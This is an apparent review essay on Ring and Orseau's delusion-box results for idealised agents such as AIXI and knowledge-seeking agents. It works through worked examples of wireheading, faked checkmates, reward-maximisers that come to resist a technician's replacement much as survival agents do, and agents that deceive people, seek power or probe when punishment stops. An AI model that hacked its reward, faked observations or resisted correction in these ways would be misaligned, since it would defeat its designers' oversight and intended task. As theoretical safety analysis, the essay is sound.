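An earlier proof had already given reason to doubt that AIXI would explore enough. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) showed that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and any static prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because Bayesian agents are normally assumed to balance exploration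 and exploitation in a principled way. The result also means that Ring and Orseau's learning agents will not always converge to their informed counterparts, as the two had expected them to.

An agent can get stuck never trying the box. With the earlier values of $\bar r = 0.9$, $c = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the agent tries the box if $P(DB)$ is above about 0.0099. Suppose $P(DB)$ starts at 0.005. The agent doesn't try the box, and playing honest chess gives it no evidence about whether the box exists, because programs with and without a box predict the same results for as long as the agent leaves the box alone. $P(DB)$ stays at 0.005 and the agent plays honest chess forever, even if the box is there and would have given it a reward of 1 at every step.

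Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much stronger result of this kind. They take any computable way of acting, $\pi$, and any small number $\varepsilon$. They then build a prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$ per step on average. They call it the dogmatic prior. It gives most of its weight to an environment $\nu$ that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. If $\xi$ is the usual mixture of all computable environments, the new mixture is

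$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

$\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so no observation can shift weight between them, and the share of $\xi$ stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is below $\varepsilon$.

Now let $\pi$ be the rule "play solid chess and never change the box's program", and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. AIXI expects less than 0.01 from any use of the box and 0.4 from its honest draws, so it never uses the box. This is a counterexample to the claim that every version of AIXI will delude itself, but it is much less useful as a safety measure. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, and the same construction could make AIXI repeat any useless routine that earned slightly more than $\varepsilon$. The designer would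 also have to supply the good behaviour as $\pi$, and would then have little need for AIXI.

The agent might also learn about the box without trying it. The chess agent stays at 0.005 only if nothing else it observes gives it evidence about the box. If it read a technical manual for its own hardware, or if a loose cable once gave it a reward of 1 for a lost game, $P(DB)$ could rise above the threshold.

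Repairing AIXI's exploration makes the agent more likely to use the box. Lattimore and Hutter built an agent similar to AIXI, but with added exploration, that acts optimally on average in the limit in every deterministic computable environment. This works for some ways of discounting future reward, including the common geometric one, but no agent can achieve it for others. Suppose the box is always available to such an agent. The best possible value is then 1 at every step, so the agent's value must approach 1 on average. If doing the intended task yields a value clearly below 1, the agent must use the box, or some equivalent trick, nearly all the time.

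Exploration on this scale is also dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that one agent of this type has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The exploration objection therefore limits Statement 1, but it exempts only agents that have failed to learn something important about their environment.

### The AIXIjs demonstration

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, presents browser demonstrations of AIXI and related agents in small simulated mazes. The software makes AIXI computable with two simplifications. In the standard set-up, the agent considers a limited set of mazes that differ only in the location of a reward dispenser, instead of all computable programs. It also samples some possible futures at random, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, instead of searching every one.

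One of the demonstrations adds a blue tile that sets every later reward to about $10^{16}$. At first the agent explores, looking for the dispenser. Once the tile is within its planning horizon of 6 steps, it stops searching and heads straight for the tile. After it reaches the tile, every action earns the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Majha and colleagues, who reused the tile in their experiments, knew of no other earlier experimental test of the theory of wireheading.

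Statement 1 is about an agent with unlimited computing power, but the demonstration shows the same preference in a crude planner that looks only 6 steps ahead. It also shows that good behaviour may reveal little about an agent. While the blue tile is out of range, the agent searches for the dispenser just as it would in a maze without the tile, so an observer who watched only then would have no warning.

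Aslanides's demonstration does not test the disputed premise, because the agent starts out knowing the whole layout except for the dispenser's location, so $P(DB)$ is in effect 1 from the beginning. The tile's huge reward also makes the comparison one-sided. If the tile had given only slightly more reward than the dispenser, the result would have shown more about how the agent weighs a certain reward earned honestly against a larger one obtained by hacking. Aslanides presents the run as an illustration, without success rates, and remarks that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward-maximiser to do.

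In another run in the thesis, Aslanides gave the agent a false belief, a dogmatic prior under which the squares next to its starting corner were very probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, but only 1 per step if it waited in the corner. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never found out. It would have stayed there even with a blue tile a few squares away, as long as it believed it couldn't reach the tile without crossing a trap.

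## Agents that seek goals, correct predictions or knowledge

If a designer responded to Statement 1 by replacing the chess agent's reward signal with a utility function that checks the reported position for checkmate, the agent could still alter that position, because it passes through the box like every other observation.

Ring and Orseau therefore considered three agents with no reward signal. They argued that goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would use the box, but a knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently. The following table compares their utility and horizon functions with those of the reward-maximising agent.

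| Agent | Utility of the history $h$ | Horizon $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The latest reward | 1 if $k-t \le m$, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the agent reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | 1 if $k-t \le m$, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 if $k-t = m$, otherwise 0 |

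### Faking a goal

The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on its observations, $u(h) = g(o_1,\dots,o_{|h|})$. The agent can reach its goal at most once. The horizon function halves the value of success for every step of delay, so the agent tries to succeed as early as possible.

Suppose the chess agent plays White, with one move per step, and $g$ returns 1 when the observations show a legal game that ends with Black in checkmate. White can do this in three moves against a careless enough opponent, but the agent expects to need ten against its real one. It could instead have the box output the three positions of the short game, and $g$ would return 1 because it has no access to the moves actually played.

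Statement 2 says that the goal-seeking agent will use the box. Let $o^+$ be the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions that the real route needs. The real route also ends with a string of observations that satisfies the goal, so $l$ is never smaller than $|o^+|$. Leaving out a factor of 2 that appears on both sides, the values are

$$\begin{aligned} v(\text{box}) &\ge P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}\\ v(\text{no box}) &\le P(DB)\cdot 2^{-l} + \big(1-P(DB)\big)\cdot 2^{-l} = 2^{-l} \end{aligned}$$

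so the agent is sure to prefer the box once

$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+|-l}$$

In the chess example, $|o^+| = 3$ and $l = 10$, so the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008. The agent fakes its win even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

The corresponding threshold for the reward-maximising agent never falls below 0.5, but the goal-seeking agent's threshold halves with every extra move that the real task needs. If the opponent could hold out for 40 moves, the threshold would be $2^{-37}$, or less than one in a hundred billion. If the agent had no chance of winning, any probability above zero would be enough. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to fake reaching its goal when the goal is harder to reach.

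The designer could make $g$ require more evidence, such as a game of at least ten moves. This raises $|o^+|$, but the box can show anything that the real world can, in no more steps. The designer can at best achieve a tie, with $|o^+| = l$ and a threshold of 1.

Once the agent has faked its win, nothing that happens later can increase its utility. All its actions are then equally good, so the tie-breaking rule determines what it does. It may therefore use the box for only three steps, but it still has no reason to play the real game.

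### Making the observations predictable

The prediction-seeking agent guesses each observation before it arrives, choosing the one with the highest probability under $\rho$. Its utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A designer might hope that such an agent would study the world to predict it better.

Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 3, that this agent will also use the box, starts from a limit on how many mistakes a good predictor can make. The agent guesses the most probable observation, so any other observation has a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true program $q$ is never eliminated, so the agent can make at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes. If $q$ has a weight of $2^{-40}$, the limit is about 40 mistakes.

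The true program is only one of many programs that contain a box. Together they have more weight than the true program alone, so the agent should need fewer mistakes to learn that the box exists than to learn everything about its environment. If the group's weight is 1/16, the same calculation gives 4 mistakes instead of 40. Once these programs hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent makes the box output something predictable, such as an empty board at every step. It then avoids the mistakes it might have made about the opponent's moves.

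This argument is looser than the one for the goal-seeking agent. Mistakes about the opponent do not help the agent tell programs with a box from those without one, so it could make all 40 mistakes and still not know whether the box exists. Ring and Orseau again assume that the agent has already explored enough to find out. An agent that already predicted its opponent perfectly would also gain nothing from the box.

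An agent that values correct predictions may not need a delusion box to guarantee them. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau described an agent that jumps into a trap where its observations will be the same whatever it does, so that it can predict them perfectly. Orseau was warning against defining knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures.

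### Why these two agents blind themselves

Unlike the reward-maximising agent, the goal-seeking agent can't follow the real game while it uses the box, because it has to replace the positions themselves. If $g$ read only part of the observation, the agent could let the rest through. The prediction-seeking agent has a reason to block everything, because it might mispredict whatever real information it let through.

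Ring and Orseau think this makes the two agents more like human drug users than the reward-maximising agent is. Their blindness doesn't matter while nothing can harm them, but it becomes a handicap when the environment can alter or destroy their code.

### Why knowledge is harder to fake

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function $u(h) = -\rho(h)$. Since $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history, the agent's utility rises as its observations rule programs out. (Ring and Orseau require utilities between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to this function would meet that requirement without changing any decision.) Its horizon function counts only the utility $m$ steps ahead, so the agent tries to know as much as possible at that point. In many ways it is the opposite of the prediction-seeking agent, because it learns most from the observations it least expects.

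Orseau explained in the MIRI interview that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows what it would be adding. Orseau suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its observations.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the effect. Suppose the agent considers eight programs, one for each combination of four possible opponents with the presence or absence of a box, and gives each program a weight of 1/8. Each game the agent observes rules out half of the remaining opponents, until one is left. The box really exists, and $m = 2$, so the agent's first decision depends only on $\rho(h)$ after the third step.

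| Plan | $\rho(h)$ after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the box show an empty board every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave the box alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show an empty board once, then leave the box alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The agent learns from the first empty board that the box exists, which rules out four programs. It learns nothing from further empty boards, because all four remaining programs predict them. If the agent never tries the box, it identifies its opponent but doesn't learn whether there is a box. The best of these plans is to test the box once and then watch the chess.

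Ring and Orseau's general argument has the same structure. Let $Q_B$ be the set of programs that contain a box, and let $q_b$ be the true program. The agent can't reduce $\rho(h)$ below $\rho(Q_B)$, whatever it tells the box to output. Observations of the inner environment can reduce $\rho(h)$ further, towards $\rho(q_b)$, so the agent has to let them through. But it has no reason to avoid a box program that keeps all the information, such as one that turns every picture of the board upside down.

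### What Statement 4 covers

Ring and Orseau write in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". They needed the word "consistently" because, as the example shows, even an ideal agent of this kind may use the box as an experiment.

The "optimal" agent here is the informed variant, which already knows the true environment. It can still seek knowledge because Ring and Orseau put the true distribution $\mu$ only into equation 2 and leave the utility as $-\rho(h)$. The agent therefore predicts its observations perfectly, and chooses the actions whose results would rule out the most programs for an agent that started from the prior $\rho$.

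Ring and Orseau expected the learning agent to behave similarly. The same expectation is wrong in general for AIXI, which can stop exploring too early, but it has better support for the knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that a learning agent of this type is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning its value converges to the best possible. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to weigh exploration against anything else, since exploring is its whole aim.

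That proof applies to deterministic environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) identifies a related condition on Statement 4: the box's programs must be unable to produce truly random output. Suppose the box could toss 20 fair coins at every step and show the results. Each set of results has a probability of about one in a million, so every step would divide $\rho(h)$ by about a million. A game of chess in the example only halves $\rho(h)$, so the agent would watch the coins instead.

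The random source could also be outside the box. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

An agent with limited computing power might have a similar problem without any randomness. It could send the box a program whose output would take it years to compute, and then be surprised by the result. The ideal agent wouldn't be surprised, because it can compute the output of any program it sends.

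### Separating noise from information

Researchers who build curious machines call the television example the noisy-TV problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes how the field moved from rewarding agents for surprise to rewarding them for gains in understanding. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) made the same change for ideal agents in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*.

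*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls the earlier type of agent entropy-seeking and the 2013 type information-seeking. The journal version of Orseau's 2011 paper, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), still describes the entropy-seeking type.

The difference depends on where an agent's uncertainty comes from. If the agent has several hypotheses $\nu$ with current weights $w_\nu$, the probability it gives to an observation $o$ is

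$$\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$$

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that $\xi(o)$ can be below 1 for two reasons. The agent may not know which hypothesis is true, in which case the weights are spread out, or the hypotheses themselves may say that the outcome is random. An entropy-seeking agent values any observation with a low $\xi(o)$, whatever the reason. An information-seeking agent values only the change in its weights:

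$$\text{information gain} = \text{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \text{Ent}(w_{\text{after}}), \qquad \text{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$$

Suppose the agent is certain that some coins are fair but thinks its next opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and one game will show which.

| Observation | Surprise, $-\log_2 \xi(o)$ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits |
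| Twenty coin tosses | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| The game | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy-seeking agent watches twenty coins, while the information-seeking agent of 2013 plays the game. Once the 2013 agent has learned that the coins are fair, it learns nothing more from a box full of them, which answers Hibbard's point about randomness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two definitions coincide in deterministic environments, where there is no noise.

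Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. So it would not jump into the trap that suits a prediction-seeking agent.

Leike and Hutter found that the entropy-seeking definition can also go wrong if the designer forgets to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In their example, the agent is in one of two environments, either of which may stop producing observations. One action has a 10% chance of producing an observation that would tell the agent which environment it is in. The other has a 50% chance of producing an observation that is the same in both. Without rescaling, the formula gives the informative action a value of 0.432 and the useless one 0.5, so the agent chooses the useless one. This happens because the formula counts the chance that the environment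 stops as something to learn from.

### Experiments and trained agents

Aslanides and colleagues compared entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, averaging results over 50 runs. Each maze had a dispenser that paid out at random 75% of the time. In one set-up, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. Once the entropy-seeking agents found it, they stayed there, because its payouts were the only thing they still could not predict. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random.

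In another set-up the agents also had to learn the layout, and the information-seeking agent explored much more of the maze than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. These results support the theory about noise but do not test Statement 4, because the mazes contained no delusion box.

The ideal information-seeking agent is uncomputable, like AIXI, and approximations to it have had mixed success. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says that methods based on information gain have strong theoretical guarantees, but need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games or robotics. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes agents trained with only internal rewards in four types of environment. Agents rewarded for information gain did well in deterministic environments but had trouble in stochastic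 ones. In the hardest case, they made highly varied observations but rarely reached the goal. A trained agent has to estimate how much it is learning, and a poor estimate can bring back the weakness that the exact definition removes.

### Whether to build a knowledge-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. They argue that it behaves as its designers specified even when it can control its own inputs, while the other agents pursue a value they can produce for themselves. This is a real advantage, and the 2013 agent strengthens the case by removing the problem with noise.

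People usually want agents to do something other than gain knowledge. A knowledge-seeking chess agent would lose on purpose if losing taught it more, and would have little reason to keep playing an opponent it fully understood. It would also value information by the number of bits, however trivial the subject. It could value an unfamiliar telephone directory more than the rules of chess, because the rules take fewer bits to write down.

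Orseau presented the knowledge-seeking agent's independence from a teacher as a strength, since AIXI needs someone to define its tasks through rewards. This independence is a drawback for a designer who has a task in mind. Rewards let the designer tell an agent what to do, although the agent can use the delusion box to fake them. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reward signal to fake, but the designer also has no equivalent way to give it the intended task.

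Hibbard objected in 2012 that these agents have very specialised utility and horizon functions, and that designers need a remedy that works for agents with many different aims. The horizon function also causes a problem if the agent could learn everything available in fewer than $m+1$ steps, because it would then lose nothing by waiting one step. The step that the horizon function counts moves forward with the agent, so it would also lose nothing by waiting again, and an unlucky tie-breaking rule could make it wait forever.

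Adding a desire for knowledge to a reward-maximising agent doesn't solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter's BayesExp agent normally maximises reward but switches to seeking information whenever it expects to learn enough. Under suitable discounting, its average value approaches the best possible. It would therefore come to rely on a delusion box or something equivalent if one were always available, as would Lattimore and Hutter's agent with added exploration.

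Hibbard argues that knowledge-seeking agents are susceptible to what he calls unintended instrumental actions, harmful steps such as spying on people or deceiving them that an agent takes because they raise its expected utility. People are among the least predictable things in their environment, so a knowledge-seeking agent would have a motive to experiment on them. It could also learn more with better instruments and more computing power, and $-\rho(h)$ includes no penalty for taking these from someone else.

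*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that value empowerment, which is roughly the amount of control their actions give them over what happens next. It finds that these agents often seek power even when no outside reward requires it. Control over its surroundings would often let a knowledge-seeking agent run more informative experiments, though such an agent needn't behave in the same way.

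Hibbard does see a limited role for the knowledge-seeking utility function. His own remedy bases utility on a learned model of the world, and in one example of it he suggests that the knowledge-seeking function could guide the agent during an initial training period, before the utility function the designer wants is used.

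## When the agent's own code can be changed or destroyed

So far, nothing could harm the agents. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the inner environment, where other things can delete or rewrite it, and ask how the same kinds of agent would behave. They argue that a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box would come to act as if its only aim were to stay intact.

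### An environment that can only read the code

Their companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, considers a more limited case, in which the agent can rewrite its own program and the environment can read the program but not change it. Ring and Orseau report that a concept of mortality emerged even in this setting. An agent that can edit itself can turn itself into a program that no longer maximises its utility, and the original agent is then effectively dead, even though the environment has not changed its code.

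The environment can also give the agent a reason to do this. *Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an environment that offers the agent more reward than it could get any other way if it makes itself unable to take any action afterwards except a default one. Read access to the agent's code lets the environment check that the agent has complied.

A utility-maximising agent accepts a genuine offer of this kind, but the offer may be false. Suppose the judge promises the chess agent a reward of 1 for every future game if it rewrites itself to resign on the first move. The agent now earns 0.4 per game from its draws, and if it accepts a false promise it will earn 0 forever. It accepts if it thinks the promise is more than 40% likely to be genuine. An agent that earned 0.9 per game would need to be more than 90% sure. The threshold was under 1% in the earlier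 example of an agent that could try the box for one step, because that agent, unlike a simpleton, could go back to work if the attempt failed.

### The destructible agent

In the full model, the agent's program is a text stored in the inner environment. Something has to run it, and no computable environment could run an uncomputable program. Ring and Orseau therefore add an oracle, an infinitely fast device outside the environment that executes whatever program it finds stored there. Each action now has three parts, and each observation has two:

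$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t,\, c'_t\rangle, \qquad o_t = \langle o''_t,\, c_t\rangle$$

As before, $d_t$ is the program for the delusion box and $a^e_t$ is the ordinary action, such as a chess move. The new part, $c'_t$, is the text the agent proposes as its own next program. The inner environment can install this text, discard it or install something else. The observation consists of the box's output, $o''_t$, and the program now installed, $c_t$.

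The agent starts with the program $c_0$, which chooses the action with the highest value under a new equation:

$$v_t(h,a) := \sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big], \qquad h'=hao \qquad (4)$$

Equation 3 takes a maximum over actions, so the agent assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Equation 4 replaces this maximum with $c(h')$, the action that the program installed at that point would choose. If the chess agent expects a technician to replace it with a program that always resigns, it predicts a future in which that program resigns. It still judges that future by its present utility function, so it has no obvious reason to install a successor with different aims.

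In this model, other things can delete the agent's code, but its thinking takes no time and uses no hardware that anyone could damage. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops both assumptions and defines intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it and limits it in time and space. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment alter the agent's memory and shows that in some environments only truly random behaviour is then optimal.

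### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent as a baseline for the other agents. Its utility is 1 at every step where $c_t = c_0$ and 0 otherwise, so its only goal is to keep its original program installed. It has the same horizon function as the reward-maximising agent.

Such an agent benefits from learning about its surroundings, since understanding a danger makes it easier to avoid. But it explores only as far as it expects to be safe, and according to Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. The argument is based on an environment $q_A$ with two actions. Action 1 is harmless. Action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and restore it on the next, which works as a punishment.

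In chess terms, suppose that playing the gambit gets the agent deleted for one game, while the solid opening does no harm. As long as the agent plays solidly, it expects a utility of 1 per game, the maximum. The gambit could be worth trying only for information that might help the agent survive later. Once $q_A$ seems likely enough, the expected loss outweighs that benefit, and the agent never plays the gambit again. If the real environment stopped resembling $q_A$ after the agent's last gambit, the agent would never find out. The proof uses Orseau's earlier technique for showing that AIXI can stop exploring too early.

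Ring and Orseau think it is intuitively clear that the survival agent won't let the delusion box interfere with its view of the world, because it needs accurate information about threats. They allow for exceptions, such as an environment that modifies any agent that doesn't use the box.

### Why a reward-maximising agent would act like a survival agent

Statement 6 says that, in a special case, the optimal reward-maximising agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. "Optimal" again means the informed variant. The special case has two conditions:

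- The installed program can only be the original agent or a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, proposes itself as the next program and makes the box output 0.
- The box can output a reward of 1 and still pass on everything the inner environment produced, including the true reward, in the other part of the observation.

The two agents have the same horizon function, so it is enough to show that their utilities match. When the original program is installed, it can have the box output a reward of 1 without impairing its view of the world. An optimal agent does this, so a reward below 1 would mean that the optimal agent was no longer installed. When the original program is not installed, the simpleton must be in its place, and the box outputs 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is installed.

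In the following example, a technician replaces the chess agent after two games with the simpleton, which loses every game. The last column assumes instead that the box keeps running the agent's overwriting program after the replacement.

| Game | Program in control | Inner reward | Reward received | Survival utility | Reward if the box stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
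| 2 | Original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Simpleton | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Simpleton | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The survival agent's definition refers to the program installed at the end of a step and the argument to the program that acted during it. The table uses the program that acted.)

The same result holds when the agent might not stay intact. If it receives a reward of 1 in every game it plays intact and 0 afterwards, its expected total reward is the sum of its chances of being intact in each game. This equals the expected number of games it plays intact, which is what the survival agent maximises. The results of the chess games no longer affect the total, unless they affect the agent's safety.

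### What the equivalence rests on

The last column of the table shows that Statement 6 depends on the simpleton. If the box stayed at 1 after the agent's destruction, the agent would expect the same total whether or not it survived. It would need to stay intact only long enough to set the box, and would then have no reason to resist the technician, so Statement 6 would fail. A real machine might resemble either case. A circuit permanently wired to the maximum reward could keep delivering it after the agent's program was gone, whereas a trick that needs the agent's constant attention would stop working when the agent was destroyed.

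The restriction to two programs also matters, because it excludes any other program that would keep the reward at 1. A third program could send the overwriting program to the box at every step and guard the machine better than the original agent does. The reward-maximising agent would install it, because it would expect more steps with a reward of 1. The survival agent would refuse, since its utility falls to 0 as soon as any other program is in place. The reward-maximising agent therefore keeps its own code only as a means of getting reward, which the two-program case obscures.

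Using the box must also be safe. Suppose that after each game in which the agent uses the box, there is a 0.5% chance that a technician notices and replaces the agent with the simpleton. The technician never replaces an agent that leaves the box alone. Over 100 games, an agent that always uses the box expects to earn a reward of 1 in about 79 of them, compared with a total of 40 from honest draws, so the reward-maximising agent uses the box. The survival agent expects to stay intact for about 79 games if it uses the box and for all 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the box alone.

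The second condition, that the agent can still see the true environment, lets it receive the faked reward while watching for danger. An agent that had to choose between the two would face the difficulty Ring and Orseau describe for their other agents.

Finally, the argument covers only the informed agent. For the learning agent, Ring and Orseau say only that it is "reasonable to assume" similar behaviour that becomes identical in the limit, and their own Statement 5 gives a reason to doubt this. If a survival agent and a reward-maximising agent can both stop exploring too early, they may settle into different habits. The reward-maximising agent may never discover the box and so keep working for the inner reward.

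Ring and Orseau generalise from the special case, claiming that real-world reward-maximising agents can, "under reasonable circumstances", behave precisely like survival agents. "Precisely" is too strong once any of these conditions fails. A weaker conclusion holds much more widely in the model. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can gain only by receiving it for longer, so if its destruction would end the reward, it has a motive to avoid being destroyed, possibly at other people's expense.

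### Agents that must choose between comfort and vigilance

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves when they use the box. This now puts them in danger, because an agent that shows itself an empty board can't see the technician.

Ring and Orseau find the goal-seeking agent's behaviour hard to predict because it depends on the goal. They consider two outcomes likely. The agent may first look for a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue the goal in the inner environment without using the box. The agent has more reason to use the box if pursuing the goal without it is dangerous.

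They write that this agent also comes to resemble a survival agent, though less closely than the reward-maximising agent does. The chess agent that fakes a three-move win needs to stay safe for only those three steps, whereas a survival agent has to protect itself indefinitely.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, which makes the box pass on the inner environment's output unchanged. If the world is complex, those observations are hard to predict, so the agent's utility stays low for a long time after its destruction. The optimal version therefore avoids being replaced, much as a survival agent does.

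With the simpleton from Statement 6, the result would be the opposite. The box would output 0 at every step, which is as predictable as a sequence can be, so a prediction-seeking agent would get its maximum utility from being destroyed. The drive to survive therefore depends on what the agent's sensors would report after its death, though this does not make the choice of simpleton wrong.

Ring and Orseau say that the learning version faces a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to live longer, but real information brings prediction errors, and gathering it may be dangerous. They suggest that such an agent may find the box quite appealing. Still, looking outside the box is sometimes worth the errors. Suppose a technician comes to replace the agent after 20 steps. An agent that never looks out is replaced and scores 20 over 100 steps, assuming that all its later predictions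 fail. An agent that looks out at every tenth step sees the technician in time and locks the door. If it mispredicts half of what it sees on these occasions, it makes 5 errors in 100 steps and scores 95.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is different

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to avoid being replaced by a simpleton, which would not choose informative actions. But according to Statement 7, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent.

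Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler, related agent that seeks surprise. Its utility is 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. If a destroyed agent receives only predictable zeros, then a surprised agent must be intact, but an intact agent may not be surprised, because it may see exactly what it predicted. (The paper swaps the labels of these two directions, but the reasoning is clear.) The surprise-seeking agent would be equivalent to a survival agent only if both directions held. They did for the reward-maximising agent, because the box could give it a reward of 1 at every step while it was intact, but no box program can make an intact agent surprised at every step.

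The survival agent would therefore stay for good in a locked room where nothing ever happened. The knowledge-seeking agent would leave once it had learned all it could there, if it expected to learn enough outside to justify the risk. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes this agent "somewhat more timorous", but that it still behaves as designed.

### Whether AIXI can foresee its own destruction

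All these agents use equation 4, which allows for the possibility that their program may change. AIXI has no such equation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its way of acting. The paper mentions a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to be simulating them.

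*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents this as a serious defect, in a dialogue between Bensinger and an invented defender of AIXI called Xia. The standard illustration is an anvil that AIXI might drop on its own hardware. AIXI can learn to predict what a sensor pointed at its memory chips will show, but it still assumes that its future actions will follow from its present memories. In the dialogue, Bensinger says that AIXI might expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls, and might even expect a better view because the camera lens would be out of the way.

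Xia first suggests using rewards to teach AIXI to avoid danger, by lowering the reward a little each time it starts to lift the anvil. *The Problem with AIXI* gives several replies:

- Some dangers give no warning. A programmer can punish AIXI for going near cliffs, but not if its job is to rescue climbers.
- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly.
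- It would learn to expect small, temporary punishments. If it thought there might be a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, it could jump to find out.
- It would notice that punishments arrive when somebody's hand is near a button, and might test whether they stop when the hand is gone.

The last reply runs into the wireheading problem again, because AIXI learns about cliffs through the same channel that it has a motive to control.

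Xia's better suggestion is to include programs that halt, so that "the program producing my observations stops" can stand for death. *The Problem with AIXI* answers that such programs would get too little weight, because whatever AIXI has observed so far, some program that produces those observations and continues is shorter than the one that produces them and halts. Xia points out that a sequence such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 suggests an end at 0. The reply is that AIXI's experience before it jumps off a cliff would rarely look like a countdown.

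Readers of Bensinger's post disputed whether AIXI needs the concept. One, itaibn0, imagined an AIXI spread over several machines in different places that share their data. It could see that whenever someone destroys a machine, it can no longer observe or act there, and from this it could learn to protect the others. Another, Cyan, wrote that people cannot imagine not existing either, but know that they will not learn or act after they die, and suggested that an AI needs no more than this. On the other side, cromulented noted that an AIXI that watched its twin being crushed would learn little about itself, because its own observations would continue.

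The machines example shows that AIXI could learn by ordinary induction to protect most of its hardware. It does not show what AIXI would expect to happen if it lost its last machine, which has never happened in its history. The anvil objection is strongest for sudden dangers like this one, which the agent has never experienced and which would destroy it completely.

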